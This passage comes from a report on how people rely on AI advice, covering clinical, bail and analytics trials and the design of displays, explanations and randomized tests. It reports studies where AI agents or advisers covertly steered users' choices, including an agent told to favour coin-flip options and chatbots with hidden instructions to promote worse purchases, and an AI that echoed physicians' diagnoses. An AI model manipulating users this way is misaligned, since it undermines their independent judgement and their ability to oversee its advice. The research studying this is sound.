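This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because participants weren't rating women below men of the same age and education. They had misjudged how education and age relate to scores for each gender. When they saw combined averages, they rated men and women with matching profiles about equally. Separate averages made the ratings more accurate but widened the difference in women's favour, so the ratings became less equal by the paper's own measure. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and accept that there may be other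 reasons to keep protected characteristics out of an algorithm. The safer lesson is to measure disparities in the final decisions as well as in the predictions.

### Relying on a model of the user

All of these methods depend on assumptions about the people who will use the algorithm.

| Method | What the designer must know about users | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the team's payoff | Their accuracy, the cost of their effort and when they accept answers | Simulated users |
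| Complementary recommendations | Which cases they decide well alone and when they comply | Online hiring game |
| TeamRules | Their accuracy, confidence and willingness to accept advice | Simulated experts |
| Multicalibration by user confidence | Their confidence before they see the estimate | Card game |
| Choosing inputs for fairer assisted decisions | Their beliefs about differences between groups | Online prediction task |

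None of these tests involved professionals deciding real cases. Before using TeamRules, a hospital would need each doctor to work through practice cases with advice, and it would have no such data for a new doctor. Wolczynski and colleagues found that the system added less value as its estimates of the expert's behaviour got worse. Checking the system on a separate set of practice cases first, and not using it if it didn't help, slightly reduced the remaining losses.

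People may also respond differently once the algorithm changes, even if the designer has good data on them. McLaughlin and Spiess built a new rule from their experiment by choosing, for each personality type, the recommendation that had led to the most accurate decisions in any group. If people always responded to a given recommendation the same way, this rule should have been at least as good as every version tested. But it was identical to the triage version, which had scored 2.8 points below the complementary one. Participants' responses probably depended on the algorithm as a whole, so a designer can't safely build a new algorithm by combining the best recommendations from old ones.

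Users' habits also change over time, which is as much a problem here as it is for learning to defer. A team that tries any of these methods should keep an ordinary, well-calibrated model for comparison. It should also find out whether changing only the display would achieve as much.

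## Choosing what the person is shown, and when

The same prediction can reach a doctor as a number, a recommendation, a recommendation with reasons or a finished piece of work. It can also arrive before or after the doctor has formed an opinion. Changing the format or timing usually takes much less work than retraining a model. But many such changes make people follow advice more often without making them any better at telling good advice from bad.

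*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right advice. The same people often do both. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that a language model's help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When only the model was right, the physicians adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When only the physician was right, they resisted the model's answer 64.6% of the time. In both situations, they misjudged whether to follow the model about a third of the time.

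A person's general willingness to switch is different from their ability to switch in the right cases, much as a doctor's threshold for flagging patients is different from their skill at ranking them. A change to the display can make people more willing to switch while leaving their ability to choose the right cases unchanged, or even reducing it.

### A score or a recommendation

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that laboratory machines and monitors give clinicians data to interpret, whereas many AI systems supply the interpretation. A recommendation goes further than a risk score because it includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky's bail reform shows how much adding recommendations can matter, since judges could already see the risk levels.

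The reform also required judges to consider risk levels, which some had been ignoring, so some of the 50% rise in lenient decisions that followed may have come from the predictions. Albright estimated how often judges had ignored the risk level from the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Judges had apparently used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the reform. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off for high risk.

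Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the label, yet lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points.

It is less certain that blame explains the effect than that the effect occurred. In Albright's model, the recommendation would have changed nothing if it worked only through judges' predictions, since those stayed the same. If it made visible mistakes less damaging to judges, they would have become more lenient, as they did. But nobody measured how much blame the judges expected. They may also have learned what risk the legislature considered acceptable, or taken the option that needed the least thought, and either would produce much the same pattern.

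Fear of blame can also push professionals to follow advice they doubt. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow a recommendation even when something about the patient suggests it is wrong. Before a hospital adds AI recommendations, it should decide how it will treat doctors who go against them in good faith.

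Whether an algorithm should recommend a decision or only show a probability depends on who should set the threshold. If a legislature has openly chosen one, a recommendation helps judges apply it. If the threshold should vary with something the algorithm has no data on, such as how much a patient fears an operation, a calibrated probability lets the doctor and patient set it themselves.

### Explanations and citations

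Designers often add explanations to an AI's advice, hoping that people will notice when the reasons are bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested this by asking people to classify reviews as positive or negative and to answer law school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved their accuracy, but the explanations did not improve it further, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. One likely reason is that people treat the existence of an explanation as evidence that the answer is right, although a system can often produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

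Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without advice, they were right 73% of the time. The advice came from either an ordinary model or models the researchers had deliberately biased.

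| Advice | Change in clinicians' accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations were heat maps laid over chest X-rays. For the biased models, they highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias. The improvement of about two points with explanations could easily be due to chance. Explanations didn't make matters worse, as Bansal and colleagues' result suggested they might, but they offered little protection. Without them, the biased advice lowered accuracy by almost four times as much as the ordinary advice raised it, so a hospital's diagnoses would become less accurate overall if its model were this biased for more than about one patient in five.

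Language models can offer citations, which seem more useful than a heat map because a doctor can check them. In the study of 46 physicians, a supporting citation was associated with a very large change in behaviour.

| How often physicians adopted the model's answer | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first | 34% | 77% |
| Model wrong, physician right at first | 8% | 65% |

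Physicians were much more willing to switch when they saw a citation, but worse at switching in the right cases. The gap between the two rows shrank from 26 points to 12. Citations might therefore achieve little overall. In the earlier example of a person and an algorithm judging 100 cases, only the algorithm was right in 15 cases, and only the person in 10. At the rates in the table, the pair would get about 84 cases right without citations and 85 with them, while the algorithm alone would get 85. With citations, the algorithm's advice would correct about 12 of the person's errors instead of 5, but new errors would cancel most of that benefit.

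These figures compare advice that carried a citation with advice that didn't, and the questions behind the two groups may have differed in other ways. A trial that added and removed citations at random would give a better estimate of their effect.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking the algorithm's answer is easier than solving the task alone, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly trace an AI's route and see whether it runs into a wall.

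Many medical explanations don't work this way. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced the model, but a radiologist still has to read the X-ray to know whether the diagnosis is right. A warning that displays a patient's recorded penicillin allergy beside a penicillin prescription is much better, because the doctor can compare the two in seconds. For citations, the best hope is probably to show the relevant passage next to the claim it supports, so that checking the claim takes less time than the reader would save by trusting it.

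### Whether the person or the algorithm goes first

People often stay close to the first figure or opinion they encounter, a tendency psychologists call *anchoring*. Doctors might therefore make better decisions if they see the algorithm's opinion only after forming their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate* (2026) with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced.

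The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis of each written case first. The other 43 used conventional resources and entered their own answers before seeing the AI's. In both groups, the AI then listed where its opinion and the physician's agreed and disagreed, criticised each proposed diagnosis and offered to discuss the case.

| Who worked on the case | Average score |
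|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians, then AI | 82% |
| AI, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored clearly higher with either order than with conventional resources. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the task that affect treatment, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant, though the interval was wide (1.1 to 16).

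This is weak evidence for putting the AI first, because the AI scored 87% on its own and gave little bad advice for anyone to resist. Deciding first is mainly meant to protect people when the algorithm is wrong, and this trial mostly rewarded willingness to follow it. Even so, among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's advice lowered scores on diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases, while improving them in 36%.

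The order also affected the AI. It was instructed to analyse each case independently, but when physicians went first, it could see their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. Some of the AI's second opinions therefore partly repeated the physician's, and a physician who took the agreement as confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice. The obvious fix is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and to hide that analysis until the physician is done.

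The comparison of the two opinions may have mattered more than their order. Everett and colleagues had used the same cases in an earlier trial, where an ordinary language model did not significantly improve physicians' performance. Physicians' baseline scores were almost identical in the two trials, as were the scores of the models working alone. But the trials had different participants and graders, and neither isolated the effect of the comparison.

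### Requiring an answer before the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. The simplest way is to require them to answer first. Buçinca and colleagues provided early evidence for it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment where people over-relied on the system less with cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

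*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) had much less encouraging results with forcing. In the study, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. According to *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% as the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to zero.

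In the last block of cases the AI was always wrong, so physicians had to override it to be right. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer got 52% of these cases right, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. With so few participants, this isn't good evidence that making physicians answer first does harm, but the results showed no sign of the expected benefit. Only 12.5% of physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

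According to the abstract, physicians' confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI, which may help explain what went wrong. A physician who keeps disagreeing with the AI can conclude that one of them is performing badly, but cannot immediately tell which. An initial answer offers little protection if the physician abandons it whenever the AI disagrees.

Neely acknowledges that 38% of the physicians in the study were still in training and that real systems rarely fail so abruptly. The sound and the visual display also contradicted each other by design in the last block, which would confuse almost anyone. But a safeguard against unexpected failures has to work in confusing situations, so the result should worry a hospital that relies on forcing alone.

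Forcing can also make people hold on too firmly to a mistaken first view. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns of this, and adds that mandatory checks can take up scarce time or become a formality. In the four unsuccessful clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians committed to an answer and then rejected most of the correct advice they needed. The clinicians listening to heart sounds, by contrast, gave up their first answers too easily.

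Both outcomes make sense if forcing increases people's commitment only when they already feel sure. Forcing would then be most useful for tasks in which people are confident for good reasons, and least useful when they are unsure or confidently wrong. This explanation needs a direct test that measures each person's confidence before the advice appears.

### Training and experience

Hospitals often respond to automation bias by training staff to use AI critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) examines how well this training protects them. The study's 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in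 the advice on three of the cases.

The physicians who received advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. Every participant had completed 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. But the trial does show that trained physicians were still highly vulnerable to wrong advice, even though they were free to ignore it.

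Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. In another experiment, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience anchored on manipulated listing prices as heavily as undergraduates did. Most of the agents denied that the price had influenced them, while the students admitted it.

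This matters for monitoring as well as training. A hospital that asks experienced staff whether the software affects their decisions may get a sincere but wrong answer. It would learn more by comparing their decisions when the advice differs.

### Agents that do the work

Until recently, most studies of advice gave people a prediction to accept or reject. AI agents do much of the work themselves, including cleaning data, choosing statistical methods and drafting conclusions. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who use agents still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in a randomised trial.

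The resulting paper, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, covers 50 analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect. Each used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, explains, there were four choices to make along the way:

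- whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- which of two standard methods to use for comparing farms
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- whether to weight farms equally or by production.

Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip secretly determined which one the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The agent was also instructed not to falsify data and to change its mind if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

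The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect. It moved analysts towards the favoured option by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but if it is right, an agent can largely determine a conclusion by influencing the earlier steps, even if the analyst resists pressure on the conclusion itself.

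Anchoring may explain part of the result. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In many of those cases the analyst probably had no opinion yet. But analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, which is more evidence that answering first is a weak safeguard.

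Neither option was wrong, so none of this is over-reliance in the usual sense. An analyst who has no preference between two sound methods loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. The institution does lose, because it may treat the analyst's signature as evidence of an independent judgement. If ten agencies use the same agent, their ten reports could agree because the agent tends to make the same choices. In a check with no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

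The agent also made the analyses better and faster. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An institution that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would probably get slower and worse work.

The trial may overstate how much an ordinary agent influences people, because its agent was instructed to argue for one side. The data were synthetic, and the analysts were new to farming and might have had firmer views in their own field. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

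The most promising remedies are to have the agent make the best case for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. The trial didn't test either. The first resembles *evaluative AI*, which sets out evidence for and against several possibilities without recommending one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists evaluative AI among the ways of getting people to consider the evidence themselves. In high-stakes work, an easy precaution would be to list every choice the agent could reasonably have made differently, and rerun the analysis with the alternatives. If the recommendation changes, a person needs to decide which choice to make and say why.

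Agents can also make mistakes that their users can't see. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science hiring assessment. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the work into parts and closely checked the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. A manager who rewarded people for the amount completed would be encouraging them to delegate more and check less.

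### Why people trust advice too little in one study and too much in another

Research on advice can seem contradictory. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave an AI's predictions too little weight. But physicians listening to heart sounds followed a failing AI, and the analysts in Anthropic's trial adopted preferences that came from a coin flip.

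Recruiters can also follow an algorithm too much. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, and varied the quality of the AI that helped them. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, because they put in less effort and spent less time on the applications.

The tasks differ in ways that explain much of the conflict.

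| People | Their own work on the case | How they could find a mistake in the advice | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Read the X-ray | Compare the prediction with the image | Gave advice too little weight |
| Recruiters with a good AI | Could skim the application | Read it closely | Followed too readily |
| Physicians hearing heart sounds | Listened to a recording | Trust their own ear over the AI | Lost confidence and missed the AI's failure |
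| Analysts with an agent | Left much of it to the agent | No clear mistake to find | Adopted the agent's preference |

The effort people put into a case before seeing the AI's answer seems to be especially important. A radiologist who has studied an X-ray has an opinion to defend and may give it too much weight, whereas a recruiter who has only skimmed an application has no opinion to compare with the AI's answer. Making people work on the case first should therefore reduce over-reliance on the AI, but it may increase under-reliance, as it seems to have done among the clinicians Campagner and colleagues studied.

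Confidence also matters, and it depends on how difficult the case is. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 228 physicians decided how to treat difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without advice, they chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. Physicians who know they are struggling have good reason to want advice, but they are also poorly placed to tell when it is wrong.

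Mistakes are hardest to resist when people have no way to see them. In an experiment published in September 2026, 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems, and some of the advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. Satisfaction surveys would not have revealed the problem, because 86.8% of participants in those decisions called one version of the misleading adviser helpful and 78.9% said the same of the other.

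People react to the source of advice as well as its content. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked education experts to review identical grading recommendations, telling some that the source was an AI and others that it was a human. According to Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, an "equity gap" in the experts' marking was 22% larger when they thought they were checking a machine's work. They were more inclined to raise a student's mark when they thought a harsh recommendation came from a machine. This shows that a label can change decisions, but not which group marked more accurately. A blind review could remove the effect of the label, but it would also hide information that people need when a human and an AI tend to make different mistakes.

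Displays should therefore be designed for the errors people make in a particular setting, rather than to correct a general level of trust in algorithms. A hospital might need to make correct advice more persuasive in one department and bad advice easier to spot in another. Under-reliance deserves as much attention as over-reliance, even though failures of oversight get more publicity. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* observes that physicians frequently dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their first impressions. By one estimate cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year, so ignoring good advice could do great harm.

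Sometimes it is best to show no advice. Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their radiology data that, unless radiologists learned to weigh the AI's predictions properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. In a later fact-checking experiment, they also found little benefit from showing people the AI's assessments of the cases it left to them. If a team has tried several displays and people still can't tell good advice from bad, it should consider dividing the cases between people and the AI instead.

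## Testing people and algorithm together

Designers have to guess how people will respond to an algorithm, and in several of the studies described so far they guessed wrong. An institution therefore needs to test the whole decision process, including the algorithm and the staff who will use it, before relying on it.

A full test measures how well people decide alone, how well the algorithm decides alone, and how well they decide together, all on comparable cases. Both solo results are needed to tell whether the algorithm improves people's decisions and whether people improve the algorithm's. In breast screening, MASAI did not measure the algorithm alone, so it could not show whether people improved the algorithm's decisions.

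### Measuring all three

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) took all three measurements in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial that prompted Everett and colleagues' work on second opinions. In late 2023 they gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

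| Who worked on the case | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The estimated benefit to physicians was two points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The result may also be specific to diagnosis. A 2026 review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, compares it with a trial of 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points. The scores in the table are now mainly of historical interest, but a trial without the third row would have suggested that the model had little to offer.

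The 92% makes GPT-4 look better than it should, because it had better instructions when it worked alone than when physicians used it. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and included the full text of each case, while the physicians wrote whatever prompts they liked. Researchers who run such tests should therefore report what information the algorithm received when it worked alone, and whether real users would have supplied it.

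*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots were far better at identifying medical conditions on their own than people were when using them. In the study, 1,298 people each read one of ten medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what to do about it. Given the scenarios directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group who could use any source they liked.

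The researchers read 30 of the conversations. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information to the chatbots, which sometimes gave misleading answers. Neither existing benchmarks nor simulated users predicted these problems. That is a good reason to use simulated users only for early design work, as Kulveit and colleagues recommend.

### Randomising cases or people

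In the simplest trial, a coin toss decides for each case whether the person sees the algorithm's advice. Comparing each person's decisions with and without advice keeps differences in skill between people from distorting the result, and even a court with one judge can run the trial. However, seeing advice in some cases can change how people decide the others. A doctor who has received fifty warnings about missed anaemia may start checking for it in every patient. Her decisions without advice then improve too, and the trial understates the benefit. The trial can also overstate the benefit if doctors come to depend on the warnings and do worse without them.

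Randomising people avoids this problem but needs more cases. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a new doctor would. If each doctor sees m patients, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for patients of the same doctor, the trial is worth about as much as one with

(number of patients) / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent patients. With 100 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 patients are worth about 5,000.

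Doctors also talk to each other and take over each other's patients. A trial can reduce this contact between its groups by randomising whole clinics or hospitals, but then it has even fewer independent units. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes randomisation by provider or institution as the usual choice for clinical trials of language models.

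Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has experienced both kinds of contamination. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in early 2025. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its signals, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

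During the study, the share of visits that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. The clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared. If Penda had randomised visits instead of clinicians, they would have applied that learning in visits without advice too, and the trial would have understated the tool's effect.

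In a later Penda trial, which also randomised clinicians, the groups still mixed. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), excluded 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups. A software error also briefly gave the tool to some clinicians who weren't supposed to have it, and clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could discuss patients. This kind of mixing usually makes the groups more alike, so it tends to hide a real benefit.

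### Why the unseen outcomes cancel

In a bail court, a trial also has to deal with selective labels, the missing outcomes of defendants who were not released. Studies of past cases handle these missing outcomes by making assumptions about how judges differ. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) that randomising the advice makes those assumptions unnecessary.

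Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 defendants into two equal groups, and the judge sees a risk score for only one of them.

| | No score shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again (misses) | 150 | 140 |
| Released, not arrested again (correct releases) | 600 | 620 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 240 |

The records show the misses, and there are 10 fewer with the score. The false alarms are the people given cash bail who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and we can't identify them from the records. We can still compare how many there are with and without the score. Let N be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. Each of them is either correctly released or a false alarm, so there are N − 600 false alarms without the score and N − 620 with it, which is 20 fewer.

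Nobody knows N. However, random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels when one number is subtracted from the other. The score prevented 20 false alarms as well as 10 misses. If a miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs c, then in general

change in total cost = change in misses − c × change in correct releases,

and the court can observe everything on the right-hand side except c, which it has to choose.

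The method gives the difference in errors but not their total. If N is 800, showing the score reduced errors from 350 to 320. If N is 700, it reduced them from 250 to 220. Either way, it prevented 30 errors per 1,000 defendants.

The calculation works even when judges have reasons that nobody recorded, which is a big advantage over most studies of past cases. It assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption could fail if a judge told a defendant their score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. The calculation also assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next.

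The definition of a correct decision is also narrow, because it depends only on what the defendant would do if released without cash bail. If somebody would commit a crime whether or not they had paid bail, cash bail counts as correct even though it would not prevent the crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that considering what the defendant would do both with and without cash bail would generally require stronger assumptions.

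### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At each first hearing, the judge could impose cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on its scores. The assessment scores a defendant's risk from their age and nine facts about their criminal history. The interim data cover 1,891 first-arrest hearings, about 40% of the cases enrolled.

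A 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge didn't see.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

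Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but didn't make the decisions detectably more accurate. Neither misses nor false alarms about whether defendants would commit new crimes changed significantly, and the estimates were fairly precise. The judge imposed cash bail about equally often in both groups (25.2% and 25.6%), so the advice seems to have changed who got cash bail in some cases without improving the choice.

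No defendant's bail depended on the recommendation alone, so comparing it with the judge is harder. The researchers could calculate what it would have been in every case, and then work out the best and worst results it could have produced. Take the 943 hearings in which the judge didn't see it. The two disagreed in 284 of them:

- In 195, the recommendation was cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. The records show what these people did. If three-quarters stayed out of trouble, roughly the rate across the trial, following the recommendation would have added about 146 false alarms and prevented 49 misses.
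- In the other 89, the recommendation was a signature bond and the judge chose cash bail. Nobody knows what these people would have done. Following the recommendation might have prevented up to 89 false alarms, or caused up to 89 misses.

Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, the recommendations would have produced 57 more false alarms than the judge did. They could have produced anywhere from 49 fewer misses to 40 more. The researchers' own bounds, which use the actual outcomes and both groups, also show that the recommendations alone led to clearly more false alarms and no clear difference in misses.

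Whether the judge or the score is better depends on how bad each type of error is. The judge was better if a false alarm was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Below that ratio the results were unclear, and the score was never clearly better, even if a miss was considered 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same information to Llama 3, an open language model that is now well behind the best ones. It too would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They then looked for the best rule for deciding which defendants' scores to show the judge. That rule would show scores only for a few very high-risk people, and would reduce the error rate by only one percentage point. They present all of these results as an illustration of their method, since the data are interim.

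### Why the bail studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they could override. This fits the finding that advice didn't help in Dane County, because a judge who overrides an algorithm in the wrong cases gains little from its advice. It is unclear why the Dane County judge did better than the score alone.

The two studies' results most likely differ because they treated thresholds differently. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so the comparison depended only on which defendants each would release. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the algorithm's recommendations unchanged, which called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still do worse in this comparison if its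 threshold for recommending cash bail is too low.

| Who decides | Given cash bail | Would have committed a crime | False alarms | Misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 90 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Score at its own threshold | 360 | 140 | 220 | 110 | 330 |
| Score at the judge's bail rate | 250 | 105 | 145 | 145 | 290 |

The score does worse than the judge in the second row and better in the third, although it ranks the defendants the same way in both. These numbers are invented, but the Dane County method works for any rule that can be calculated from the records. The researchers could test this explanation by setting the score's threshold to match the judge's bail rate.

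Several other differences could matter:

- **The judges.** Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges, some of whom probably beat the algorithm. The Dane County paper describes the same judge deciding with and without the score, and that judge may have been unusually good.
- **The algorithm.** The Public Safety Assessment's thresholds lead to too much detention in some places, and Dane County may be one of them.
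- **The decision and outcome.** Angelova and colleagues looked at release and counted missed court dates as well as new arrests. The Dane County results concern cash bail, which some defendants pay, and new crimes.
- **The method.** Angelova and colleagues had to extend a line to estimate what detained defendants would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided that assumption, but could only give a range for the score alone.

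A court shouldn't assume that either result applies to its own judges. The Dane County trial shows that a court can run a randomised test while judges still make the final decision.

### Better notes and healthier patients

A trial can show that an arrangement improves something without showing that it helps the people affected. Korom and colleagues' study of Penda's tool, for example, covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the records from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

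Patients' own reports showed no clear difference between the two groups. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The calls reached only about 40% of patients. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, funded the study, helped write it and selected the physicians who rated the records.

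The physicians who rated the visits saw only what clinicians had written down. The tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so a visit could look better in the notes without the patient getting better care. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors.

Agweyu and colleagues' trial at Penda, from April to July 2025, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by an expert panel. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 was also consistent with no effect. The tool might have prevented 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one. As in the earlier study, reviewers gave higher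 ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool.

Clinicians' responses may have limited the benefit. In a sample of 1,000 visits with red warnings, the panel considered about 92% of the warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these visits, and the panel thought their decision to follow it or not was unjustified in 71.6%.

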